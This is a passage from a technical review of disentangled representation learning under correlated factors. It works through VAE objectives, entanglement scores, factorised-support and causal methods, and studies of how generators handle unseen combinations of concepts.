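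5. A model that may mix the factors can use $f_\theta = f^*$. Then $p_\theta(c) = p^*(c)$, and the divergence is zero.

Step 3 needs a condition that the proof leaves out. In general,

$$D_{KL}\big(p^*(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) = D_{KL}\big(p^*(c) \,\|\, p_\theta(c)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p^*(x)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p^*(c \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(c \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last term compares the true distribution of factors given an image with the model's. If every image determines its factors, this term is zero and step 3 is correct. Otherwise, the disentangled model may lose less than the proof implies, or nothing. Suppose a photographer crops every picture at the ankles, so the images depend on height but not on foot length. A disentangled model with the right distribution of heights would match these images perfectly, however strongly height and foot length are correlated.

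The proposition also depends on the fixed, independent prior. If the prior had a correlation of 0.8, latent variables equal to height and foot length would match the data with no loss. A flexible prior removes the disentangled model's disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues identified. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still called learning causally related factors without labels an open challenge, though Simon and colleagues have since proved that dependent factors can be recovered under certain extra assumptions.

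The result has two further limits. The proof requires $f^*$ to be smooth, so it covers factors with a continuous range of values but not yes-or-no concepts such as cow and camel. Also, a VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood rather than the likelihood itself. Träuble and colleagues therefore conclude only that such methods "might have a bias *against* disentanglement", and they use experiments to test whether the bias matters.

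### The loss for height and foot length

Let $c_1$ be height and $c_2$ foot length, with the same bell curves and correlation of 0.8 as before, and assume that each image shows both clearly. A disentangled model has to generate them independently. The best it can do is to get the distribution of each one right. Its remaining loss is then the mutual information between them:

$$D_{KL}\big(p^*(c_1, c_2) \,\|\, p^*(c_1)\,p^*(c_2)\big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = 0.51 \text{ nats per image}.$$

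A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A loss of 0.51 nats means the true distribution assigns a typical example about 1.7 times the probability density that the disentangled model does. The loss rises steeply with the correlation, from 0.02 nats at a correlation of 0.2 to 0.14 at 0.5 and 1.96 at 0.99.

A model that mixes the two concepts can avoid the loss. The sum $c_1 + c_2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3.6} = 1.90$, and the difference $c_1 - c_2$ has one of $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, and for bell curves this makes them independent. The latent variables

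$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{1.90}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{0.63}$$

therefore follow the prior exactly, and the model loses nothing. The variable $z_1$ represents overall size and has a correlation of 0.95 with both height and foot length. The variable $z_2$ represents how tall a person is relative to their feet.

The disentangling penalties increase the difference between the two models. If the encoder's noise is small, latent variables that equal height and foot length have a total correlation of 0.51 nats, which for two variables is the same as their mutual information. The ordinary VAE objective includes this term once. β-TCVAE with $\beta = 6$, the value Chen and colleagues used to compare methods, multiplies it by six, giving a penalty of 3.1 nats. The mixed latent variables have a total correlation of zero, so they incur no penalty at any $\beta$.

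Sum and difference are one of many mixtures that fit, because rotating $z_1$ and $z_2$ by any angle gives another pair of independent bell curves that matches perfectly. But if height and foot length change different pixels by about the same amount, sum and difference are the only mixture (apart from their order and signs) with perpendicular effects on the image. The encoder's simple noise should therefore make the VAE more likely to learn this mixture.

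None of the rotations recovers the two concepts. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove for linear transformations that making latent variables uncorrelated can weaken but never improve their match with the concepts they should represent. By their formula, each latent variable in the best possible uncorrelated pair for this example has a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other. A disentangled variable would have a correlation of 1 with its own concept.

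### What each model does to an edit

For a person with a height of $+2$ and a foot length of $+1.6$, the length that this height predicts, lowering the disentangled model's foot variable by 1 shortens the feet by 1 and leaves the height unchanged. In the mixed model, lowering $z_1$ by 1 reduces height and foot length by 0.95 each. Lowering $z_2$ by 1 reduces height by 0.32 and lengthens the feet by 0.32, so neither edit isolates a concept. To shorten only the feet by 1, a researcher would have to lower $z_1$ by 0.53 and raise $z_2$ by 1.58. Choosing those amounts requires knowing how the model mixes the concepts.

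The disentangled model has a different weakness. If a researcher encodes images of many people and replaces each person's foot variable with a random draw from the prior, height and foot length become independent. In about 16% of the edited images, foot length is then more than three conditional standard deviations from its expected value given height, compared with 0.3% of the original images. The prior can't be used to detect these mismatches, because the disentangled model assigns them far too much density. At a height of $+2$ and a foot length of $-2$, its density is about five million times the density in the data. In the mixed model, redrawing $z_1$ or $z_2$ in the same way leaves the distribution of images exactly the same.

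This is a dilemma for anyone who wants to explain a classifier by editing one latent variable. Disentangled latent variables isolate the concepts but can easily produce off-distribution inputs. Mixed variables produce ordinary inputs when their values are ordinary, but editing one changes several concepts at once. The proposition doesn't imply that either kind is preferable. Träuble and colleagues prefer the disentangled kind, partly because they want models that can represent a change in foot length at a fixed height.

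An entangled model can isolate one of the two concepts, which slightly weakens the dilemma. Let $z_1 = c_1$ and $z_2 = (c_2 - 0.8c_1)/0.6$. These variables are also independent and follow bell curves, so this model matches the data. Changing $z_2$ changes only foot length, and ordinary values of $z_2$ keep it within the normal range for the person's height. But raising $z_1$ by 1 raises height by 1 and foot length by 0.8, so the model doesn't isolate height. Standard VAE training also does little to favor this solution, because the effects of the two latent variables are not perpendicular.

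### Results from 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested whether real VAEs behave in this way. They took datasets in which the factors vary independently and resampled them so that one pair of factors became correlated. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. For continuous factors, the three values tested, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, correspond to correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16, so the strongest correlation is close to the one in the height and foot length example. All other factors stayed independent.

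They trained six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three others that also push the latent variables towards an independent prior. Each method had six penalty strengths and five random seeds, which makes 180 models for every version of the data and 2,880 in total. Another 1,380 models received extra information in the form of pairs of related images, which brings the study to 4,260. (Those models separated the correlated factors much better.)

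To measure how much two factors share latent variables, the researchers adapted a procedure from the longer 2020 paper by Locatello and colleagues. They trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent variables and recorded how much each prediction relied on each latent variable. They linked a factor to a latent variable whenever this reliance exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold until the two factors were connected through shared latent variables. The threshold at which this happens is the pair's entanglement score, and a higher score means the pair is harder to separate.

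The table gives the average score for the correlated pair, followed in brackets by the median for the other pairs.

| Data and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | not tested | not tested |
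| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | not tested | not tested |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

On Shapes3D the effect is large and grows with the correlation. It almost disappears at $\sigma = 0.7$, as expected given how small the likelihood loss is for weak correlations. The scores move in the same direction on MPI3D and on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, but by much less, so the size of the effect on Shapes3D doesn't generalize. For dSprites, part of the reason may be that the images don't fully determine the factors. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so its image doesn't determine its exact orientation.

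The results for individual methods on object size and viewing angle fit the argument about the penalties. Without correlation, the score was 0.08 for β-VAE, 0.05 for β-TCVAE and 0.03 for FactorVAE. At the strongest correlation, the order reversed, and the scores were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.48. The two methods that specifically penalize total correlation therefore separated the factors better than β-VAE when the factors were independent, but worse when they were strongly correlated. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it covers only one pair of factors, with 30 models per method, and the penalty strengths are not directly comparable between methods.

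The mixtures also had the expected form in Shapes3D models trained on data with stronger correlations. Two latent variables typically encoded both object size and viewing angle. One changed them together along the line of the correlation, like $z_1$, and the other changed them perpendicular to it, like $z_2$. Moving the second variable through its whole range often seemed to produce only combinations that were common in the training data. Träuble and colleagues also measured how much predictions of one correlated factor, made from the latent variables, depended on the other factor. This dependence also grew with the correlation, which matters if one of the factors is a protected characteristic such as sex.

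### Why overall scores missed the problem

The usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, since each score covers all the factors and only one pair was correlated. The DCI score illustrates how much averaging can hide. It measures how far each latent variable's usefulness is concentrated on a single factor, and then averages over the latent variables. Suppose there are six factors, as in Shapes3D, and six equally important latent variables. Four of them each encode one factor, and the other two are equal mixtures of the same two factors. A pure variable scores 1 and an equal mixture scores $1 - \ln 2/\ln 6 = 0.61$, so the average is

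$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.61}{6} = 0.87.$$

Mixing a pair completely therefore lowers the DCI score by 0.13. A drop of this size would be hard to notice, because in Simon and colleagues' experiment, the scores of ten β-VAEs that differed only in their random seed varied by ±0.30 around their average.

When Träuble and colleagues calculated the scores for only the two correlated factors, DCI revealed the entanglement, but the other scores still showed little or no trend. Some scores cannot detect this entanglement because of how they are defined. The β-VAE score, for example, can be perfect even when the latent variables are linear mixtures of the factors, as $z_1$ and $z_2$ are.

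The number of correlated pairs therefore matters when a newer method gets a good overall score on correlated data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that does not penalise dependence. Its DCI score on Shapes3D was 0.84 without correlations and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs, at $\sigma = 0.1$. The result for one pair is weak evidence that the method separates correlated factors, because even complete mixing would lower the score only modestly. The result for three pairs is better evidence, because if the pairs share no factors, they cover all six, and complete mixing within each pair would reduce even a perfect score to 0.61.

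## Can correlated concepts be separated with other assumptions or with labels?

When concepts are correlated, penalizing dependence between a VAE's latent variables pushes the VAE towards variables that mix the concepts. Researchers have tried to fix this by replacing the independence assumption with one that correlated concepts can satisfy, or by training on more than unlabelled images.

### Requiring every combination to be possible

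Roth and colleagues ask only for a factorised support, in which any values that occur separately can also occur together, however rarely. To train a network towards this property, they measure how far a batch of encoded images is from having it:

$$\hat d = \sum_{i<j} \; \max_{z \in Z_i \times Z_j} \; \min_{z' \in Z_{ij}} \; \lVert z - z' \rVert.$$

The set $Z_i \times Z_j$ pairs every value of latent variable $i$ in the batch with every value of latent variable $j$, while $Z_{ij}$ contains only the pairs in which both values come from the same image. The Hausdorff distance for variables $i$ and $j$ is the largest distance from any pair in the first set to its nearest pair in the second. The network is trained to reduce the sum of these distances over all $i$ and $j$. It could make this sum zero by giving every image the same latent values, so Roth and colleagues keep the reconstruction term,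 which rewards the network for retaining information.

Set A, the photo collection with a few cows on sand and a few camels on grass, has four kinds of scene. The table shows two encodings of them, one with a variable for each concept and one with the sum and difference of those variables, each divided by $\sqrt 2$.

| Scene | Separate variables | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
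| Camel on sand | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cow on sand | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Camel on grass | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

With separate variables, pairing the values 0 and 1 gives the same four points, so the distance is 0 regardless of how common each scene is. The mixed variables take three values each, which makes nine pairs, and five of these never occur. Each of the five, such as (0, 0.71), is 0.71 away from the nearest point that does occur. The distance is 0.71, so the criterion favours the separate variables.

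Set B has no camels on grass, so with separate variables the pair (0, 1) is missing, at a distance of 1 from the nearest remaining point. With mixed variables the distance is still 0.71, so the mixture scores better on the criterion. An encoder can reduce the distance to zero by giving the three scenes the values 0, 1 and 2 of a single latent variable and keeping the other constant. Even on set A, a single variable with four values reaches zero and ties with the correct solution. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the criterion among methods without an identifiability guarantee, meaning a proof that the data determine the factors up to their order and scale.

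Roth and colleagues nevertheless got better scores with it. They trained more than 20,000 models on three standard image sets, using correlations of the same form as Träuble and colleagues used, but stronger. The table gives median DCI disentanglement scores on Shapes3D, measured on uncorrelated test images.

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the Hausdorff criterion |
|---|---|---|
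| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair of factors, σ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all others, σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

They report an improvement of up to 61% over standard methods, and the medians in the last row give a slightly larger figure. But these scores don't show that the criterion separates the correlated factors. An otherwise perfect model that completely mixed three separate pairs of factors would score 0.61, well above the 0.48 in the fourth row. The criterion also raised the score when no factors were correlated, so part of the gain probably comes from separating the other factors better. Barin Pacela and colleagues found almost no gain in their own comparison on Shapes3D, where the criterion scored 0.71 and β-VAE scored 0.70.

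The correlated pairs are also likely to be a problem. At σ = 0.1, a combination of opposite extremes is more than $10^{21}$ times less likely than a matching one, so the support is factorised in theory, but such combinations almost never appear in practice. If we treat values more than 0.3 apart as never occurring together, the data form a diagonal band. The separate variables then have a Hausdorff distance of 0.49, because the corners are empty. Their sum and difference have a distance of only 0.15, because the band is nearly a rectangle in those coordinates. As with set B, the mixture scores better on the criterion.

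### Adding a condition on how factors affect the image

Simon and colleagues prove that a factorised support is enough to recover correlated factors if each factor also changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others and some technical conditions hold. They use the position of a ball on a field to show that perpendicular effects alone are not enough. The position can be described by two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, or by distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, small changes to the two numbers move the ball in perpendicular directions. Every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but some distances are possible only in certain directions. On a football pitch of 105 by 68 metres, for example, a ball 60 metres from the centre must be near a corner. Requiring every combination to be possible therefore selects $x$ and $y$.

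They tested the theorem by training 720 models on synthetic data that met both conditions. Models with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. Models without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. The experiment supports the theorem but doesn't test whether the concepts in ordinary photographs meet its conditions.

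A stronger assumption about the image can replace the assumption about which combinations of factors occur. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by what they do to an image and allows almost any distribution over them. In the simplest case, each factor changes a separate set of pixels. Another version lets the sets overlap, which allows for shadows and partly hidden objects, provided that no set contains another. The support doesn't have to be factorised, as long as each factor can vary slightly around every combination that occurs and the support meets some restrictions on its overall shape. A diagonal band would qualify, but yes-or-no concepts would not, because they can't vary slightly.

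Barin Pacela and colleagues also avoid assuming a factorised support, but they recover less. They look for sharp jumps in the data's density that occur at the same value of one factor whatever the values of the others. If height had such jumps at 160 and 180 cm, for example, their method would be guaranteed to recover which of the three ranges a person's height falls into, but not the exact height. On Shapes3D their method scored 0.80, against about 0.70 for β-VAE, even though the images did not clearly have such jumps.

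### Independence among examples with the same label

Labelling every concept in every training image specifies what each latent variable should represent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that even these labels are not enough if training also forces the latent variables to be independent. Suppose one variable determines a person's height and another determines foot length. Height and foot length are correlated, so the two variables must carry information about each other. If training makes the variables independent, at least one of them must lack some information about its own concept.

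Funke and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear model that estimates two attributes from noisy measurements. The attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training. The table gives the share of the attributes' variance that each version of the model explains.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8, as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
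| Labels and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With labels only, the model estimates each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one. Including the other measurement helps while the attributes are correlated, because foot length helps correct a noisy measurement of height, but it adds error once the correlation is gone. The independent version uses 1.07 times the attribute's own measurement minus 0.46 times the other. For someone with a height of +2 and the expected foot length of +1.6, it estimates a height of only +1.4, so it is wrong even for people with typical proportions.

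The last row replaces independence with a weaker condition. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the attributes and $z_1$ and $z_2$ their latent variables. The conditional mutual information $I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1)$ measures how much $z_1$ and $z_2$ reveal about each other among examples with the same value of $s_1$. Funke and colleagues require

$$I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_1) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad I(z_1; z_2 \mid s_2) = 0.$$

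The variable for height may still be correlated with the variable for foot length across the whole population. But among people of the same height, the height variable must not vary with the foot variable, so the model can't use foot length to estimate height.

To train larger networks, they used FactorVAE's shuffling procedure but combined latent values only from images that share a label. On CelebA, they sampled faces so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8, which made unsmiling men rare. A network trained on labels alone failed to recognise 49% of these faces. With the conditional penalty, this fell to 25%.

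That is a large improvement, but the method needs labels for some images, and the shuffling works only for attributes with separate categories. Someone also has to decide in advance which correlations the network should ignore. Funke and colleagues used ordinary encoders because the VAE objective pushes towards the plain independence they wanted to avoid, so their results concern recognising attributes, not generating edited images.

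On set B, the conditional penalty can't distinguish an encoder that recognises camels by shape alone from one that also requires sand. The two produce the same outputs on every training photograph, so if one satisfies the conditions, the other does too.

### A hundred labels

Träuble and colleagues used labels only after training, to undo the mixing. For each of the two correlated factors, they found the latent variable that was most useful for predicting it. They then fitted a linear regression from these two variables to the two factors, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. For the mixed model of height and foot length, the correct regression would be

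$$\text{height} = 0.95 z_1 + 0.32 z_2, \qquad \text{foot length} = 0.95 z_1 - 0.32 z_2.$$

On Shapes3D, 100 labelled images reduced the average entanglement score of object size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation. The score was 0.08 in models trained without the correlation, so the labels removed about 70% of the difference. Using 10,000 labels lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.15. At a weaker correlation (σ = 0.4), 100 labels reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

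This correction assumes that two latent variables contain the correlated pair and little else, which was not true of every model. It also relies on a straight line, which suits ordered factors such as size better than colours. Träuble and colleagues found that a small neural network could reduce the entanglement further in such cases.

The linear assumption matters most for unusual combinations. A height of +2 with a foot length of −2 corresponds to $z_2 = 6.3$, while few people in an ordinary sample of 100 would have a value beyond 2.5. The regression would have to extrapolate far past its labelled examples, so a small error in the coefficient 0.32, or a slight curve in the true relationship, would have a large effect.

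### Pairs of images that differ in one factor

Träuble and colleagues also trained VAEs on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without telling the network which one. The method compares the two encodings, treats the latent variables that differ least as unchanged, and replaces their values in both encodings with the average before decoding. A VAE that mixes factors reconstructs such pairs badly. If two people have the same height but feet that differ by 0.85, a typical difference under the Gaussian model, $z_1$ differs by 0.45 and $z_2$ by 1.34. Averaging either variable loses part of the difference. If each factor has its own variable, only one variable differs, and averaging the other loses nothing.

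The resulting models were much better disentangled, often with a perfect DCI score, even at the strongest correlation, although the pairs never broke that correlation. When one of the two correlated factors changed, its new value was drawn from its distribution given the other factor, so most changes were small. A network can therefore use many small differences in foot length at a given height to learn that foot length is a separate factor, without seeing a tall person with tiny feet.

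Träuble and colleagues suggest that neighbouring frames of a video could supply such pairs, for example when a robot arm moves and the rest of the scene stays the same. They also note that it may be impossible to change a person's sex or race to produce a pair. Age has the same problem, because two photographs of someone taken 30 years apart usually differ in hair colour as well. If every cow in a collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, no pair would differ only in the animal or only in the background. One could make the pairs by editing photographs, but a generator used for the editing would already have to be able to change one concept alone.

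Set B is more promising because it contains cows on both grass and sand, which could form pairs that differ in background, and both animals on sand, which could form pairs that differ in animal. If someone could match the pose and lighting closely enough, these pairs might give the two concepts separate variables, even though the set has no camels on grass.

### Modelling one concept as a cause of another

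The repairs so far try to make each concept adjustable without affecting the others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, instead let the latent variables influence each other as the concepts do. Their model starts from independent noise variables $\varepsilon$ and computes the latent variables as

$$z = A^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad z = (I - A^\top)^{-1} \varepsilon.$$

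The entry $A_{ji}$ is how strongly concept $j$ affects concept $i$. If age affects hair greyness with a strength of 0.8, then $z_{\text{hair}} = 0.8\, z_{\text{age}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hair}}$. Raising $z_{\text{age}}$ by 1 raises $z_{\text{hair}}$ by 0.8, but changing $z_{\text{hair}}$ does not change $z_{\text{age}}$.

Yang and colleagues tested this on drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. When they changed the pendulum's angle, the shadow moved and changed length to match. On CelebA, changing the smile also changed how open the mouth was, but opening the mouth didn't produce a smile.

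Editing age in such a model also changes the hair, so it measures age's total effect on a classifier. To measure the direct effect, a researcher has to hold the hair variable at its original value, which brings back the unusual old face with dark hair. Changing an effect without changing its cause also produces off-distribution inputs. For example, Yang and colleagues suggest removing the shadow while keeping the pendulum and the light, which creates a physically impossible scene.

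The model has to assign the causes correctly, and neither height nor foot length causes the other. *On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2022) studies factors that are correlated only because of common causes. Changing one of these factors should leave the others unchanged, and the paper proposes a score that falls when two factors share latent variables. Under this approach, it is an error if lengthening the foot in an edited image also makes the person taller, whereas a CausalVAE with an arrow from foot length to height would produce that change by design.

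CausalVAE also depends heavily on labels, because Yang and colleagues trained it with a label for every concept. They measured how closely each latent variable matched its label on a scale from 0 to 100%. CausalVAE scored 95% on the pendulum images, while a VAE that used the same labels but had no causal layer scored 94%. On another synthetic dataset, the model without the causal layer scored higher, 76% to 72%. No model without labels scored above 35% on any dataset. The labels therefore account for most of the match between variables and concepts, and the causal layer's main contribution is to carry changes in causes through to their effects.

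### Guarantees that need interventional data

It's often impossible to tell from ordinary photographs which of two correlated concepts causes the other. Suppose age and greyness both follow standard bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. A model in which age affects hair and one in which hair affects age can produce the same distribution of photographs, but they predict different effects from dyeing someone's hair. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) states that researchers generally can't infer the causal graph of the latent factors from observational data alone.

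Many guarantees therefore require interventional data, meaning images collected after a change in how a factor gets its value. The review describes results that need a perfect intervention on every latent factor. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms intact. One result needs two such interventions per factor. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results with weaker requirements. Some allow soft interventions, which alter a factor's dependence on its causes without removing it, and others don't require researchers to know which factor an intervention changed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model's assumptions, the number of different interventions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors, even if each intervention changes several unknown factors.

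Some methods don't use interventions, but they need other assumptions. The results by Simon, Matthes and Barin Pacela and their colleagues recover factors without interventions or labels, but don't determine which factor causes which. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* replaces labels with the assumption that each factor is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Even recovering the right factors may not be enough. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which the latent variables are correct up to order and scale, but the causal model built on them misrepresents the interventions.

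A method can still fail in practice when its stated requirements are met. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They controlled all five factors (the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters), so they could generate the correlations and interventions that each method required.

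None of the methods consistently recovered the factors. One was given 60,000 images, with a separate set for an intervention on each factor. Its latent variables had an average correlation of 0.29 with the true factors, and it produced a very different causal graph in each of five runs. The correlation was 0.89 on simulated images of the same tunnel, which lacked the noise of a real camera and light source. Another method failed on both real and simulated images, even though it was given the factor that had been changed at each step. The photographs did contain the information, since a network trained with labels could reliably predict the colours and angles from them. The study tested only three methods, so others might work, but images of the tunnel are far simpler than a photograph of a cow in a field.

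### Combinations that never occur

Suppose one of these repairs succeeds completely on set B, so that a VAE has one latent variable for the animal and another for the background. During training, its decoder has generated cows on grass, cows on sand and camels on sand. Two decoders could generate these three scenes identically, and so have the same reconstruction error on the training photographs, but differ when given the values for "camel" and "grass". One might generate a normal camel in a meadow, and the other a camel with a cow's head. Neither labels nor pairs of training photographs can distinguish the two decoders, because no training photograph shows a camel on grass.

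An assumption can rule out the second decoder, for instance that the background never affects the animal's pixels. But no one can check that assumption using the photographs. Simon and colleagues require every combination to be possible, and they compare this requirement to an intervention because it ensures that the dataset covers all the combinations. Set B does not meet this requirement, and no training method can change that. If someone took camels to a meadow and photographed them, the new pictures would show what that combination looks like, and the second decoder would reconstruct them badly.

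## What does a generator produce for a combination it has never seen?

Suppose a researcher has a disentangled VAE trained on set B, the collection with no camels on grass. The researcher encodes a photograph of a camel on sand, switches the background variable to grass and decodes the result. The output could be:

- a correct picture of that camel on grass
- a picture in which the animal has changed as well, so that a cow stands on the grass
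- an artefact, such as a brown smear in a meadow or a camel with a cow's head.

A single pixel is enough to show that all three are compatible with a perfect fit to the training data. Let $a$ be 1 for a camel and 0 for a cow, and let $b$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. Any decoder's value for the pixel can be written as

$$x(a, b) = x_0 + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab.$$

The three kinds of training scene determine $x_0$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but do not constrain $\gamma$, because $ab$ is zero in all of them. If $\gamma = -\alpha$ at every pixel, the decoder generates a cow on grass. If $\gamma = -\beta$ at every pixel, it generates a camel on sand, and the edit has no effect. One choice of $\gamma$ at each pixel gives the correct picture, and most others give artefacts.

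The decoder's structure determines which $\gamma$ it ends up with. A decoder that draws the animal and the background with separate internal units, and then places one over the other, can reuse both parts in a new combination. If its units instead respond to whole scenes, no unit matches a camel on grass. The unit for the most similar scene may then dominate and produce a cow on grass, or several units may respond weakly and produce a blend. (If the latent variables mix the two concepts, the animal can change even with a faultless decoder, because moving either variable changes both.)

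### Two studies with opposite results

Träuble and colleagues found that a model trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data could reconstruct very unusual combinations. They chose the model with the best overall DCI score out of 180. Two of its latent variables mixed object size and viewing angle. It reconstructed six pictures with very unusual combinations of size and angle, such as a large object at a small angle, and changing the other factors in these pictures had the expected effect. In a plot of the two mixed variables, the familiar combinations formed part of a tilted grid, and the new ones continued it. They report similar plots for other models, including some trained on data in which object colour was one of the correlated factors. They judged the results by eye and on selected examples, which show that correct recombination is possible, but not how common it is.

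In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed some combinations entirely from the training data. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D in two main conditions. In the easier one, they divided each of the five dSprites factors into three ranges and left out one of the 243 resulting combinations: small ellipses in one corner of the image, within one range of orientations. In the harder one, they left out every square in the right half of the image, about a sixth of the dataset. The training data still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

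All the models could reconstruct the missing ellipses, but none could reconstruct the missing squares, regardless of how disentangled their representations were. Models with entangled representations tended to put a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled models generated the most similar shape they had seen there. A researcher would find the second error harder to notice than a blob, because the image is plausible but shows the wrong concept.

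Another of their experiments is closer to counterfactual editing. The network received two pictures and an instruction to copy one property, such as shape, from the second picture to the first. The table shows the network's average error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

| Combinations left out | Error on training combinations | Error on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 37 | 14 |
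| All combinations of two factors over a range | 50 | 346 |
| All values of a factor beyond a cut-off | 32 | 19,139 |

The last row is a different problem from the other two, because the network never saw those values in any combination.

### Encoder or decoder?

To reconstruct a picture, the encoder has to find the right latent values and the decoder has to generate the picture from them, so you can't tell from a bad reconstruction which of the two failed.

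The 2021 study tested the decoder alone by giving it the true factors in place of an encoder's output. Even with this perfectly disentangled input, the decoder failed to draw the missing combinations. Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested the encoder alone in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022). They trained a complete model on all the data, froze its decoder and retrained the encoder without the test combinations. The retrained encoder assigned the wrong latent values to images of those combinations. An encoder trained with labels to output the true factors also failed, and its outputs shifted towards combinations it had seen in training.

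Either half can therefore fail alone. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) provides more evidence about the encoder. Classifiers trained to read shape and size from the latent variables of disentangled models were accurate on ordinary test images but often no better than chance on new combinations of the two. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that encoders were typically unreliable off-distribution, however disentangled they were. When the input showed an object in an unfamiliar colour, the generator always drew it in a colour from the training data.

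For counterfactual editing, the decoder matters more than the encoder because the researcher starts from a familiar photograph, which the encoder can usually handle. The new combination first appears when the decoder receives the edited latent values.

### Why the results differ

The table compares what the researchers left out of training and what happened when they tested it.

| Study | Rare or missing combination | Result |
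|---|---|---|
| Träuble and colleagues | Large object, small viewing angle | Correct |
| Montero and colleagues, 2021 | Small ellipses in one corner, at some orientations | Correct |
| Montero and colleagues, 2021 | Squares in the right half | Blob or wrong shape |
| Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Pill shapes in blue or purple | Wrong shape, right colour |
| Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Cylinders in half of the vertical positions | Wrong shape, roughly right position |
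| Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls | Correct |
| Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | Correct |

One difference is how completely the combinations were missing from the training data. Träuble and colleagues describe theirs as having zero probability, but the formula they sampled from never reaches zero. At σ = 0.2, opposite extremes of size and angle are about 270,000 times less likely than matching values. Values half the range apart are only about 23 times less likely, so the training data included many pictures partway towards the unusual combinations. The decoder could extend a gradual trend from these. Montero and colleagues removed every example from whole blocks of combinations.

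The factors also differ. In the 2022 study, all the failures involved an object's shape together with its own position or colour. Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive, because they jointly determine the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, so a network can learn each separately. This explains the contrast within their own experiments well, but it doesn't fully explain the success of Träuble and colleagues, since an object's size and the viewing angle also affect the same pixels. Size and angle do have an order that shapes lack, since a square is not a value between an ellipse and a heart. But discreteness alone may not be the obstacle, because a model with discrete latent variables also failed on the missing squares, and in the plots by Träuble and colleagues the pattern continued even for colour, which they treat as a category.

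Tests of a different decoder also suggest that shape matters. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019), Watters, Matthey and colleagues used a decoder that receives each pixel's coordinates along with the latent values. They reported almost perfect generalisation when the training data left out a region of horizontal and vertical positions. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result by training on circles that never appeared in the middle of the image. The same kind of model failed when they trained it on squares and triangles and left only the squares out of the middle.

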